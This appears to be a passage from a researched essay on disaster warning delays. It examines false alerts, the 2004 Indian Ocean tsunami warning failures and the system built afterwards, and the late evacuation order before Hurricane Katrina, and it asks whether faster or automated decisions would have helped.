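The main objection to automatic warnings is that a machine can send a false warning as quickly as a correct one. On 4 December 2025, people in northern California and Nevada received phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that never happened. It was ShakeAlert's first alert for a nonexistent earthquake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* (2025). That is one in 171 alerts, or about 0.6 per cent.

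The system required several seismometers to agree, which should screen out a single broken one. According to preliminary findings in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), five stations seemed to agree, but the same communications fault had caused false readings at three of them. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth had picked up local noise. Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence than it seems if one fault can affect several at once.

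A larger error followed in Japan on 16 October 2026, when the public warning system predicted a magnitude 9.9 earthquake and the highest class of shaking from Hokkaido to central Japan. The real earthquake, near Kamchatka, had a magnitude of 6.9, and Japan barely felt it. Japan's weather agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, and 14 trams in Sapporo stopped for several minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted*. A later report, The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*, traces the error partly to a 2022 update in which programmers accidentally left out a safeguard against distant data that they had added in 2020.

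People send false alarms too. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile, and the public did not learn for 38 minutes that the alert was false. The Federal Communications Commission later found that the officer who sent it had mistaken a drill for a real attack, although officials had first blamed a wrong choice from a computer menu. The agency had neither prepared a correction nor settled how to issue one, so it took a series of consultations to withdraw an alert that one person had sent in a moment.

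If the missile had been real, a faster decision would have given people little extra time. RAND's *Deadly Delay* (2018) puts the flight from North Korea to Hawaii at 20 to 30 minutes. The military might need five minutes to detect the launch and tell Hawaii. An officer would then need about one minute to send the prepared message, which might take another 12 to 15 minutes to reach phones. Sending the message automatically would save about one minute of that 18 to 21 minute total, while a faster phone network could save more than ten.

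In Los Angeles County, the software failed after staff made a sensible decision. On 9 January 2025 they prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge, but the software sent it to phones across the county, which has almost 10 million people. An investigation by Congressman Robert Garcia concluded that staff had marked the correct area and that this information had probably been lost in a network disruption. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later. Large fires were burning elsewhere in the county, so residents had good reason to believe the warning.

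### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Defenders of automatic warnings reply that the public is more forgiving than officials fear. In the Japan Meteorological Agency's surveys, the share of respondents who said they had acted on an earthquake warning rose from 63 per cent in 2019 to 77 per cent in 2021, even though the agency had badly overestimated an earthquake in July 2020. The agency changed some of the questions between the two surveys, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign of a sharp fall. After two earthquakes near Ridgecrest in 2019, Los Angeles residents complained that they had received no phone alerts, even though the shaking in the city was too weak to do damage, and the city lowered its alert threshold in response.

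Evidence from other hazards is mixed. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolina coast through two hurricanes in 1996 and found that a needless evacuation for the first had little effect on whether people left for the second. But in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's false-alarm rate increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

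These results may be compatible. Dow and Cutter studied people who had lived through one recent false alarm and could see that the storm had been real, while Simmons and Sutter studied places where false alarms were routine. An occasional false alarm probably does little harm to trust if the authorities explain it, but frequent ones probably do more. The effort and expense of responding should matter too. A family that has driven for hours and paid for a hotel because of a false alarm has more reason to ignore the next order than one that only had to get under a table.

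### Where the two views part

People who accept all this about earthquakes can still disagree about other disasters, because they assume different steps cause the delay. An instant decision would have saved little time at Oroville, or in Hawaii had the missile been real. A machine that also detected the threat and sent the warning could save more time, but it would need access to several organizations' instruments and permission to use their alert systems.

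People also disagree about whether anyone would carry out a faster order. Train brakes respond every time, but residents check a warning before they act on it, and they may take longer to check one from a machine if they don't know who is responsible for it.

Officials decide in advance which thresholds will stop trains, so earthquake early warning supports agreeing on decisions ahead of time at least as much as it supports machine judgement. The case for giving an AI system discretion is strongest when a hazard takes a form that no rule anticipated and there is no time to ask a person. But designers have also had the least opportunity to test what the system will do in those situations.

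Those who favor a wider role for AI can answer that a single system doing the work of many agencies would not have to wait for other agencies. It could remove coordination delay only if those agencies gave it their data and authority, which they would have to negotiate before the disaster.

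## Tsunami warning since the Indian Ocean disaster of 2004

The same tsunami can leave some people a few minutes to escape and others most of a day, so one event can be used to test both views. The tsunami of 26 December 2004, which followed a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off northern Sumatra, killed about 228,000 people around the Indian Ocean. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), waves struck the nearest coasts within 20 minutes and north-eastern Somalia after seven hours.

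In 2004, the countries around the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system. NOAA's Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii was best placed to notice the danger, but it was responsible only for the Pacific.

### What the warning centre knew, and when

The table follows a timeline that NOAA (2004) corrected in January 2005, partly using phone records. Times are in minutes after the earthquake began, at 2:59 pm Hawaii time. Asterisks mark times that NOAA was still checking.

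| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | An alarm goes off at the centre |
| 11 | Staff send other Pacific observatories their first estimates; they put the magnitude near 8.0 |
| 15 | First bulletin: no tsunami threat to Pacific coasts |
| 16* | Waves begin to strike northern Sumatra and the Nicobar Islands |
| 65 | Second bulletin: magnitude 8.5, with a possible tsunami near the epicentre |
| 91* | Staff phone Australia's weather bureau, find the line busy and call its emergency agency instead |
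| 106* | Waves begin to strike Sri Lanka, India and Thailand |
| 211* | Waves reach the Maldives |
| 253 | Reuters reports that a tsunami has hit Sri Lanka |
| 266 | Harvard seismologists estimate magnitude 8.9; a tide gauge at Cocos Island shows a half-metre wave |
| 273 | Staff email tsunami scientists that a destructive tsunami has crossed the ocean |
| 421* | The US State Department phones the centre |
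| 436 | Staff brief the US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius |

The first magnitude estimate was too low because staff calculated it from only two minutes of shaking, while the fault was still breaking. Fryer, a tsunami researcher in Hawaii, explained this in *Indian Ocean tsunami offers valuable lessons* (2005). Fryer says the fault broke for six minutes, while Menke and Levin's *A Strategy for the Rapid Determination of the Magnitude of Great Earthquakes* gives about 500 seconds. By either figure, the estimate left out at least two-thirds of the time the fault was breaking. Each additional unit of magnitude means ten times the ground movement and about 32 times the energy.

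The epicentre was also misleading, because it marks only where a fault starts to break, and this fault broke northward from there for 750 miles. The tsunami went west to Sri Lanka and east to Thailand. Staff had thought that any wave crossing the ocean would head south-west towards Madagascar and take hours to arrive, and that Sumatra would shield the Asian mainland. Charles McCreery, the centre's director, said they had assumed that a magnitude 8.0 earthquake would do damage only in Sumatra, according to Democracy Now!'s *Scientists Originally Underestimated Size of Earthquake* (2004).

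In NOAA's preliminary timeline, NOAA (2004), the centre's staff read news of deaths in Sri Lanka about 151 minutes after the earthquake, an hour before the waves reached the Maldives. In the corrected timeline, they read it after 253 minutes, 42 minutes after the waves reached the Maldives. Fryer, who wrote before the correction, also says the centre learned of the tsunami much earlier than the corrected timeline does.

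### Where the warning failed on each coast

In Aceh, at the northern end of Sumatra, the waves began to arrive about a minute after the warning centre in Hawaii issued its first bulletin. Over 167,000 people died in Indonesia, 73 per cent of all the deaths. A message from Hawaii could have saved almost none of them. Their only usable warning was the shaking, and few people knew what it meant, so the warning chain failed at the point where people should have started to protect themselves.

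According to Fryer, Thailand received the second bulletin about 41 minutes before the waves arrived. But the bulletin described a possible tsunami "near the epicenter", which gave officials little reason to clear beaches on the far side of Sumatra. The failure there was in assessing the threat, and the public got no warning. Many tourists on the beaches did not recognise the retreating sea as a sign of danger.

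India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not belong to the Pacific system and never got the bulletin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*. Warnings also failed to spread within Sri Lanka. In LIRNEasia's *Tsunami Timeline* (2005), the tsunami hits Kalmunai on the east coast at 8:27 am and Galle in the south-west at 9:30. Word of the tsunami did not reach people in its path in the south-west during those 63 minutes. Warning and evacuating them required only a phone call and someone with the power to clear the coast, not a seismologist. Railway controllers reportedly stopped other trains on the coastal line but could not get an answer from a station in time to stop the one in which more than 1,000 people died.

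India had a similar chance. Indian newspapers reported that staff at the air force base on Car Nicobar told the mainland that the base was flooding while the waves were still crossing the Bay of Bengal. They also reported that the weather department faxed its alert to a former science minister. The Maldives had the most time of the three, because the waves struck there more than an hour and a half after they reached Sri Lanka.

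Somalia had seven hours before the tsunami arrived, but it had no central government and so no national official to notify. Forced Migration Review's *An African perspective on the tsunami* reports 290 deaths in Somalia, 10 in Tanzania and 2 in Kenya.

Reports conflict on when Kenya cleared its beaches, though the country is often held up as having used its time well. On the day itself, Mail & Guardian's *Tidal waves hit Africa* (2004) reported that officials in Mombasa had forced more than 10,000 holidaymakers off public beaches. But the waves arrived in the early afternoon, about nine hours after the earthquake, and VOA reported that the order to clear all beaches came on Sunday evening. Inter Press Service wrote that a death in Malindi had prompted the order, and a later Mail & Guardian report said the authorities sealed off beaches on Monday. Some people clearly acted in time. In IPP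 Media's *East Africa remembers victims of deadly Indian Ocean tsunami*, a coast worker recalls heeding a warning and telling colleagues to stay off the ocean. Most likely, news from Asia led to some local clearances before or during the waves, and the national order came afterwards. That order can't explain Kenya's low death toll, and the waves there were also much smaller than in northern Somalia.

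### Nobody to call, or nothing to tell them?

McCreery told the Los Angeles Times that his staff had no contacts in their address book for that part of the world. Many people took this to mean that scientists knew thousands were about to die but could not find a phone number. The newspaper wrote that the scientists suspected a deadly wave within minutes.

Kelman (2006), in *Warning for the 26 December 2004 tsunamis*, concludes that it was unreasonable to expect an effective warning given the knowledge and procedures of the time, and that people did as much as was feasible on the day. Governments had known about the risk but had prioritized other things.

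Kelman's argument is stronger for the coasts around the Bay of Bengal. Even with a perfect list of contacts, the centre would only have sent a bulletin about a possible tsunami near Sumatra, and Thai officials had that bulletin but still issued no warning.

His case is weaker for Africa. After 273 minutes the centre's staff knew that a destructive tsunami had crossed the ocean, and they told scientists by email. They did not brief the embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius for another 163 minutes, by which time the waves had passed Mauritius and begun to reach the Horn of Africa. Those 163 minutes look like a clear case of coordination delay. In *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*, an official NOAA history, Senesac and Romano say the centre helped alert East African nations "well in advance" and may have saved thousands of lives, but NOAA's own corrected timeline gives little support for that.

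Better seismology could have helped the nearer coasts. Menke and Levin show that 30 minutes of data were enough to estimate the magnitude at 8.77, above the 8.6 they take as the danger level for an ocean-crossing tsunami. They used slower seismic waves and compared the ground movement with that of an earlier earthquake nearby. If the centre had done this at once, it would have known of the danger 76 minutes before the waves reached Sri Lanka, India and Thailand. But they designed the method after the event and tested it on only two earthquakes, and the centre would still have needed someone to send the correct magnitude to.

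A warning system for the Indian Ocean could have been set up before the disaster. NOAA says people had asked for a warning programme outside the Pacific since 1985, with little result. In September 2004, Geoscience Australia's magazine described the danger to the whole ocean (AusGeo News, 2005). In a letter to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the earthquake scientist Thomas Jordan blamed the lack of a warning system rather than a lack of scientific understanding. On this view, most of the delay had built up over the previous twenty years, and no one on duty that day could have made up for it.

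### The system built since

In June 2005 the countries around the ocean set up a coordinating group under UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. A first version of their system was running by July 2006. It works in stages:

1. Seismometers detect an earthquake, and a regional centre estimates its place and size.
2. The regional centre sends a bulletin to a national centre in each country.
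3. Tide gauges and deep-ocean sensors show whether there is a tsunami. A sensor on the seabed measures the change in water pressure and passes it to a buoy, which sends it on by satellite.
4. The national centre decides whether to warn the public.
5. Local authorities order and run any evacuation.

The centres in Hawaii and Tokyo issued the first bulletins, and Australia, India and Indonesia have since taken over. Every bulletin from Hawaii stated that only national and local governments could decide on the state of alert. The system connected people who had not been in contact in 2004, but left the authority to act with those governments.

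Equipment improved quickly. UNESCO's *12 September 2007 Indian Ocean Tsunami Event* (2008) reports that the core network had more than 40 tide gauges by September 2007, up from 11 before the disaster. *Twenty years after the world's deadliest tsunami* (Goering and Dusanapudi, 2024) reports that Thailand connected its alerts to about 60 coastal sirens, which could sound within seconds. Goering and Dusanapudi write for the Pacific Disaster Center, which supplied the software.

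### The alert of September 2007

On 12 September 2007 a magnitude 8.4 earthquake off Bengkulu, in Sumatra, led to the new system's first ocean-wide alert. UNESCO then sent a questionnaire to 25 countries, and 21 answered.

The centre in Hawaii issued its first bulletin 14 minutes after the earthquake. Six countries reported getting it within the same minute, but Madagascar received it 75 minutes late. Pakistan received its first bulletin of the day, from Tokyo, nearly four hours after the earthquake. Timor-Leste had no national centre open around the clock.

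Twelve countries issued some form of warning. The last column below compares the time of each warning with the earliest wave arrival time that the Hawaiian centre had forecast for that country.

| Country | Minutes from learning of the earthquake to first warning | Basis of the warning | Minutes left before the first expected wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 3 | Own centre | 8 |
| Thailand | 4 | Own centre | 218 |
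| India | 12 | Own centre | 123 |
| Australia | 25 | Own centre | 36 |
| Malaysia | 27 | Own centre and bulletins | 324 |
| Sri Lanka | 35 | Bulletins | 177 |
| Bangladesh | 66 | Bulletins | 331 |
| Mauritius | 96 | Bulletins | 303 |
| Mozambique | 96 | Bulletins | 454 |
| Tanzania | 100 | Bulletins | 434 |
| Maldives | 102 | Bulletins | 146 |
| La Réunion (France) | 148 | Bulletins | 260 |

By this measure, the detection problem of 2004 was largely gone, and most of the remaining delay was inside national governments. Mauritius and Mozambique received the bulletin 14 minutes after the earthquake and warned the public 96 minutes later, so 87 per cent of the 110-minute delay came after the bulletin arrived. Officials in Mozambique spent part of those 96 minutes meeting with the Red Cross, the police, the army, and the health and marine authorities.

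Not all of this delay was harmful, since a country with five hours to spare has time to confer. But distance doesn't fully explain the differences, because Malaysia had more time than the Maldives and warned its public much sooner. The figures are also self-reported and don't always agree. UNESCO gives both 13:02 and 13:20 for the Maldives' public warning. Thailand's early message went only to officials, and its sirens did not sound.

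National and local authorities sometimes acted separately. India's Home Ministry ordered no evacuation, but the state of Orissa ordered one after reading the bulletin from Hawaii. Phone networks became overloaded in Sri Lanka and the Maldives, and officials in Madagascar could not reach key people.

Bangladesh moved about 1.5 million people from the coast within three hours of its warning, using a programme it had built for cyclones. It could act this quickly largely because it already had volunteers, shelters and a familiar routine, which officials needed only to activate. No tsunami reached Bangladesh, and the waves elsewhere were mostly small. UNESCO worried that needless evacuations could breed complacency, although they were also good practice.

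### Coasts that have only minutes

In 2007, Indonesia issued a tsunami warning 4 minutes and 22 seconds after the earthquake started, but by then people around Bengkulu had begun to leave.

The islanders of Simeulue, off Aceh, fled to the hills after the 2004 earthquake. A tsunami had killed many of their ancestors in 1907, and families had passed down a story about it, with a word for the wave, *smong*, and a rule to run for high ground after a strong earthquake. *Smong* (2006), by Brian McAdoo and colleagues, who visited afterwards, reports that only seven of about 78,000 islanders died. The waves reached the northern village of Langi about eight minutes after the earthquake, which would have been before the warning centre in Hawaii had issued anything, and all 800 or so residents survived.

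Because the islanders knew the story, nobody had to notify an official, wait for a decision, or send or receive a message. Simeulue also has hills close to its villages, while much of Banda Aceh is flat and crowded, so the same rule would have saved a smaller share of people in Banda Aceh. The rule also fails when the shaking is weak, and people then need a machine to warn them. In July 2006, an earthquake that ruptured slowly off Java, and that many people on the coast barely felt, caused a tsunami that killed more than 600.

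Speed matters most on coasts close to where a tsunami starts. Fryer estimated that a tsunami from South Kona, in Hawaii, would reach the Kona coast in five minutes, as long as the warning process took. He wanted seismometers that could set off sirens within seconds. When an earthquake struck near Samoa in 2009, the centre in Hawaii took 15 minutes to issue its bulletin, too slow to help the islanders, according to Live Science's *Tsunami Warning System Didn't Help Samoans*.

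Japan came close to what Fryer wanted. On 11 March 2011 its weather agency issued a tsunami warning three minutes after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake began off the north-east coast. But the agency first estimated the magnitude at 7.9, so it forecast waves of 6 metres in Miyagi and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. The actual waves were over 10 metres high in many places. Some residents who heard the 3-metre forecast trusted their sea walls to protect them. The agency raised its forecast after 28 minutes, by which time power cuts had silenced many televisions and loudspeakers.

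The error had much the same cause as the one in Hawaii in 2004, and the same problem affects earthquake early warning. Waiting for a better estimate would also have led to deaths, because many people left on the first warning. Since 2013, Japan's meteorological agency has still warned quickly, but when its first estimate may be too low, it assumes the worst plausible earthquake and describes the expected waves as "huge" instead of giving a height it can't yet estimate precisely.

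Even a warning issued within three minutes would have come too late for some people in Palu, Indonesia. On 28 September 2018 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake shook the city, which lies at the end of a narrow bay. The country's weather agency issued a warning after about five minutes. Matías Carvajal and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly Instantaneous Tsunamis Following the Mw 7.5 2018 Palu Earthquake*, analysed 38 videos and found that waves had struck places around the bay within a few minutes. Landslides probably caused some of these waves, and a system that forecasts waves from the earthquake alone would miss them. The shaking had also cut power and phone lines. More than 4,000 people died or went missing, many of them where the ground had turned to liquid mud. An automatic alert might have saved a minute or two for those who could still receive it, but the shaking had already warned everyone that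 a tsunami might follow.

### Kamchatka, and what is still missing

The Pacific system had an ocean-wide test on 30 July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. The first estimates were again too low, at about 8.0. Twelve minutes after the earthquake, Japan's weather agency issued an advisory for waves of up to 1 metre. It did not raise this to a warning for 3-metre waves until 75 minutes after the earthquake, less than an hour before the first waves reached Hokkaido.

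This time they had contacts, gauges and plans, and the late correction did little harm. Japan told about two million people to evacuate, and Chile, across the ocean, moved some 1.4 million. The tsunami flooded the port of Severo-Kurilsk, near the earthquake, but killed nobody there. The authorities had rebuilt the town on higher ground after a tsunami killed some 2,000 people there in 1952. Waves were less than two metres high on most distant coasts, so this tsunami did not test how many lives the evacuations could save. The evacuation in Japan also led to a death, when a woman's car went off a cliff as she drove to safety.

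The Kamchatka case is weaker evidence about the Indian Ocean, where the countries are poorer and the gaps are larger. After a magnitude 8.6 earthquake off Sumatra in April 2012, residents of Banda Aceh fled by car and motorbike and jammed the roads. The tsunami was small. A quicker warning would have put the same vehicles on the roads a little earlier.

Another gap is in detection. In December 2018, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea between Java and Sumatra. There was no large earthquake to set off an alarm, and people received no official warning before the waves, which killed more than 400.

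Equipment also breaks down. Indonesia's disaster agency said in 2018 that none of the country's tsunami buoys had worked since 2012. Goering and Dusanapudi cite a World Meteorological Organization finding that only 38 per cent of countries have comprehensive systems for monitoring and forecasting several hazards. Ray Shirkhodai, who runs the Pacific Disaster Center, told them that global coverage is technically feasible but the hard part is paying to keep the systems running, especially for small nations.

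## Hurricane Katrina and the timing of evacuation orders

Officials have days to act before a hurricane arrives, so the seconds a machine could save hardly matter. Yet the mayor of New Orleans ordered everyone to leave less than 21 hours before Hurricane Katrina reached the Louisiana coast at 6:10 am on Monday 29 August 2005, and more than 70,000 people were still in the city when it did. Levees and floodwalls failed, and water covered about four-fifths of New Orleans. By the following January, officials had counted about 1,100 deaths in Louisiana.

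The House Select Committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), concluded that accurate and timely forecasts had prevented further deaths. It blamed Governor Kathleen Blanco and Mayor Ray Nagin for waiting to order a mandatory evacuation, although they had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall.

### The forecasts and the decisions

Most of the times in the table come from *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), a timeline in the Senate homeland security committee's report. The rest come from two other chapters of that report, *Katrina Strikes* and *Pre-Storm Evacuations*. Louisiana calls its counties parishes.

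| Time | Hours before landfall | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 11 am | 67 | Computer models shift towards New Orleans | |
| Fri 4 pm | 62 | Official track moves 170 miles west, to the Mississippi coast | |
| Fri 10 pm | 56 | Landfall expected just east of New Orleans | |
| Sat 4 am | 50 | Direct hit on New Orleans expected | |
| Sat 7:30 am | 47 | Conference call with state and parish officials: surge of 15 to 18 feet | |
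| Sat 9 am | 45 | | Coastal parishes begin to evacuate |
| Sat noon | 42 | | Nagin tells his staff to draft a mandatory order |
| Sat 1 pm | 41 | | Nagin says he will call a voluntary evacuation |
| Sat 4 pm | 38 | | Motorways become one-way out of the city |
| Sat 10 pm | 32 | Hurricane warning; surge of 15 to 20 feet, locally 25 | |
| Sun 7 am | 23 | Katrina reaches Category 5, the highest class | |
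| Sun 9:30 am | 21 | | Nagin orders a mandatory evacuation |
| Sun 4 pm | 14 | First official forecast that water could top the levees | |
| Sun 5 pm | 13 | | One-way traffic ends |

On the Saturday morning call, a federal forecaster told Blanco and the emergency officials that the storm was heading "smack dab" through metropolitan New Orleans. The mandatory evacuation order came 26 hours later, or about 27 and a half hours later according to the House committee, which places the order at around 11 am on Sunday.

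Nagin first warned the public at 1 pm on Saturday, five and a half hours after the call, urging people to start moving right away. The mandatory evacuation order did not come until Sunday.

For people with cars, the evacuation went well. During Hurricane Ivan in 2004, parishes had disagreed about who should leave first, and drivers from New Orleans had spent an extra 12 to 15 hours in traffic. The state then rewrote its plan with Mississippi and 13 parishes, which signed an agreement in April 2005. Coastal parishes would leave first, starting 50 hours before landfall. New Orleans and neighbouring Jefferson Parish would follow at about 30 hours, when police would open all lanes to outbound traffic (contraflow). During Katrina, police started contraflow eight hours early. About a million people left, delays never exceeded two or three hours, and no cars were waiting when contraflow ended.

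FactCheck.org's *Katrina*, citing the Houston Chronicle, reports that the mandatory order left less than half the time before landfall that researchers had judged necessary to clear the city. That implies a clearance time of more than 40 hours, so the order would have had to come by early afternoon on Saturday. But the state's plan put New Orleans in the last group to evacuate because St. Bernard Parish, to the south-east, has one way out, and its emergency director feared that his residents would get stuck if the city emptied first. The two requirements were hard to meet together, because the city needed more than 40 hours and the last group had only 30.

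### Who could give the order, and why it took so long

Mayor Nagin could order an evacuation without anyone else's permission. According to the city's emergency plan, quoted in *A Failure of Initiative*, Louisiana law gives the governor the power to order an evacuation, and an executive order delegates that power to each parish. The mayor could use "any necessary and reasonable force" to make people leave. Governor Blanco could also have ordered the evacuation herself.

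In practice, almost no official in Louisiana, Mississippi or Alabama was willing to force people from their homes. Jefferson Parish ordered a mandatory evacuation only for its low-lying Gulf coast. Its emergency director thought such an order could not be enforced, and estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of residents left anyway. Blanco said the word "mandatory" added nothing to telling people to get out. The House committee disagreed, because officials who use the word are also warning people that the government may be unable to help them if they stay.

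Nagin's staff spent 21 and a half hours on the order, or 83 per cent of the time between the conference call and the order's release. The city had never issued a mandatory evacuation order and had no draft ready. Officials had to work out who could stay, how to enforce the order, and what transport they had. The first version exempted essential city workers, utilities, hospitals, and hotels and their guests. Senior staff added the media and nursing homes, and then Terry Ebbert, the city's homeland security director, advised against exempting nursing homes. *A Failure of Initiative* cites news reports that Nagin was still asking lawyers on Saturday afternoon whether the city would be liable for businesses' lost revenue.

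Officials in St. Bernard Parish had similar worries. A mandatory order there meant closing three refineries, which took 8 to 12 hours and cost more than a million dollars each time. The parish's emergency director said afterwards that Thursday might have been a better day to call for an evacuation, but it was sunny that day and he feared people would think he was crying wolf.

The questions about exemptions, enforcement and liability did not depend on where Katrina was heading. *Pre-Storm Evacuations* points out that the city could have answered them when no storm was threatening. A quicker decision-maker on Saturday morning would have faced the same unanswered questions. The delay is therefore better evidence for agreeing on decisions in advance than for either of the two main views.

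### People without transport

According to the city's plan, about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own. Officials expected 100,000 to 150,000 people in the region to remain, some because they refused to leave and others because they couldn't. Ebbert later said that most of the 100,000 left behind "chose to stay".

Some evidence supports his view. A state official estimated that 250,000 vehicles remained in New Orleans, and cars stood in the driveways of many of the dead. But a family with two cars can leave in one, and a car is little use to someone who can't pay for fuel and a hotel. *Pre-Storm Evacuations* adds that Ebbert's claim seems to count people taken to the Superdome, a stadium inside the city, as having evacuated. After the mandatory order, police and firefighters asked people to go to pick-up points, and city buses took them to the Superdome.

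Whether the buses could have taken them out of the city instead depended on the number of buses, drivers and trips. The Regional Transit Authority had 372 buses and 650 drivers, and estimated that each bus could carry 40 people with luggage. About 100 drivers volunteered. Safety was at least 45 to 80 miles away, so the table assumes a six-hour round trip, which allows four trips in 24 hours.

| Buses running | People per trip | People moved in 24 hours |
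|---|---|---|
| 100, one for each volunteer driver | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| All 372 transit buses | 14,880 | 59,520 |
| 600, a target that planners set in July 2005 | 24,000 | 96,000 |

These estimates are generous because drivers need rest, loading takes time, and contraflow makes it harder for empty buses to return. Still, 100 drivers could have moved thousands of people before the storm.

The transit authority offered its help on both Saturday and Sunday. Joseph Matthews, who ran the city's emergency preparedness office, turned it down because he had no shelters to send people to. Nearby buses stood idle, which points to a failure of coordination, but more phone calls that weekend would not have been enough to fix it, because drivers were scarce and the buses had no agreed destination.

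The city had started to arrange both. In late 2004 its health director, Kevin Stephens, drafted agreements with the railway company Amtrak, the transit authority, the school board and two other cities. Ebbert stopped the work in June 2005, when hurricane season began, saying that the city couldn't "go to war" while still drafting its plan. The state's transport department had signed a plan that made it responsible for evacuation transport, but its secretary, Johnny Bradberry, told the Senate committee that it had done nothing to meet that responsibility.

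Blanco did not ask the federal government for transport before the storm, and federal officials did not offer any, although the law allowed them to help without a request. Each level of government could say that another was responsible. FactCheck.org also cites Amtrak's claim that the city declined several hundred places on a train that left empty on Sunday evening. Nagin denied receiving any such offer.

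### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, the year before Katrina, more than 300 officials spent eight days planning for a similar disaster. The imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, was a slow-moving Category 3 that put New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. Louisiana had asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund such planning in 2000. To save money, the organisers left out evacuation before landfall, partly because other studies had covered it, according to *Hurricane Pam*, another chapter of the Senate report. FEMA later postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel.

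At a workshop in July 2005, Matthews told state and federal officials that the city had buses but lacked drivers. Participants agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be ready 50 hours before landfall, though mainly to move people after the storm. They judged their transport planning less than 10 per cent complete. The contractor hurriedly delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

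The Hurricane Pam exercise did some good, as rescuers in Katrina used its method of taking people first to the nearest high ground. Madhu Beriwal, who ran the exercise's contractor, thought officials had also acted with its projected deaths in mind. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, Beriwal (2006) told the Senate committee that Pam had projected a 36 per cent evacuation and 61,290 deaths, whereas in Katrina 80 to 90 per cent of people left and about 1,100 had been reported dead. She thought the effect of the high evacuation rate was clear.

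The evacuation rate explains only part of the difference. Pam's figures imply that about 5 per cent of the 1.2 million people who stayed would die. At that rate, roughly 10,000 to 19,000 of the 10 to 20 per cent who stayed for Katrina would have died. More than 3,000 people were still missing when Beriwal testified, but even if all of them had died, the total would have been far lower. Katrina moved faster than the imaginary storm, and Pam's assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

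### What the late order did and did not cause

Levee failures caused much of the flooding. The surge poured over some levees and eroded them. Floodwalls on the 17th Street and London Avenue drainage canals broke even though the water never reached the top. *A Failure of Initiative* cites a press analysis which found that at least 588 bodies were recovered from neighbourhoods that would have stayed largely dry if the levees had held. With sound levees, many of those people could have survived at home, regardless of when the evacuation order came.

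The slow federal response caused other harm. FEMA first asked the US Department of Transportation for buses at about 1:30 am on Wednesday, 43 hours after landfall. By Wednesday about 23,000 people were in the Superdome, in heat and darkness and without working toilets. Another 19,000 or so gathered at the city's convention centre, which had no official supply of food or water. General evacuation of the Superdome began on Thursday and ended on Saturday afternoon. The evacuation was late partly because failed communications slowed the planning, and partly because officials began arranging it only after the flood.

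A death can have several causes, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a separate share of the deaths. An elderly woman who drowned at home might have lived if the floodwall had held, if a bus had taken her away on Sunday, or if the city had persuaded her to leave on Saturday. There is less evidence that the late order led to deaths. The president of the state's nursing home association said that at least one home could not evacuate because it found no bus drivers by the time the order came. The coroner for New Orleans estimated that 20 per cent of the city's victims drowned, but many bodies had decomposed too badly to establish a cause of death.

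### If the order had come a day earlier

If Nagin had issued the order at 9:30 am on Saturday, two hours after the conference call, nursing homes would have had another day to find drivers. Undecided residents would have had more daylight and more chances to get a lift. The 100 volunteer drivers could have made several trips if the city had found somewhere to send people.

Nearby parishes give some idea of how many more people might have left. Plaquemines Parish ordered a mandatory evacuation at 9 am that Saturday. Its emergency director put the evacuation rate at 93 per cent and its sheriff at 97 to 98 per cent, and only three people died there. But Plaquemines is a thin strip of land reaching into the Gulf, and its residents know how exposed they are. St. Bernard also called for people to leave early, and 92 per cent of its 66,000 residents did. Its coroner still counted 123 victims, roughly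 one for every 43 people who stayed, and most of them drowned in their homes.

An earlier evacuation order probably would have saved some lives, though the Senate committee concluded that nobody can know how much difference it would have made. It would not have repaired floodwalls, brought in drivers or opened shelters, and it might have filled the roads before people in the southern parishes had left.

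### Was New Orleans unusually late?

*Community Response to Hurricane Threat* (Lehman, Lindell and colleagues, 2020) used post-storm surveys to measure when local officials issued evacuation warnings. Nearly 30 per cent of jurisdictions issued them before the National Hurricane Center's hurricane warning, and only 5 per cent waited more than 25 hours after it. New Orleans issued its mandatory order eleven and a half hours after the hurricane warning, well within the usual range.

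The timing followed an S-shaped curve. A few places acted very early, most acted within a middle period, and a few came late. In emergencies that develop quickly, by contrast, the curve rises steeply from the start. A standard formula for an S-shaped curve is

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − m) / s))

where F is the share of jurisdictions that have issued a warning by t hours after the hurricane warning, m is the median and s sets how spread out the times are. The two percentages above fit a curve with m at 5.6 hours and s at 6.6. On that curve, about 71 per cent of jurisdictions would have acted by the time New Orleans did. An order on Saturday at 9:30 am, twelve and a half hours before the warning, would have been earlier than about 94 per cent.

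This is only a rough guide, because Lehman and colleagues found a different curve for each of three kinds of storm track. They also counted evacuation warnings of any kind. By that measure New Orleans would be early, since Nagin's voluntary call came nine hours before the hurricane warning. Either way, critics who say he should have ordered everyone out on Saturday morning are asking for something few officials do. The critics may still be right, because New Orleans lay below sea level, had few roads out and needed longer to evacuate than most places, so typical timing could have been too late there.

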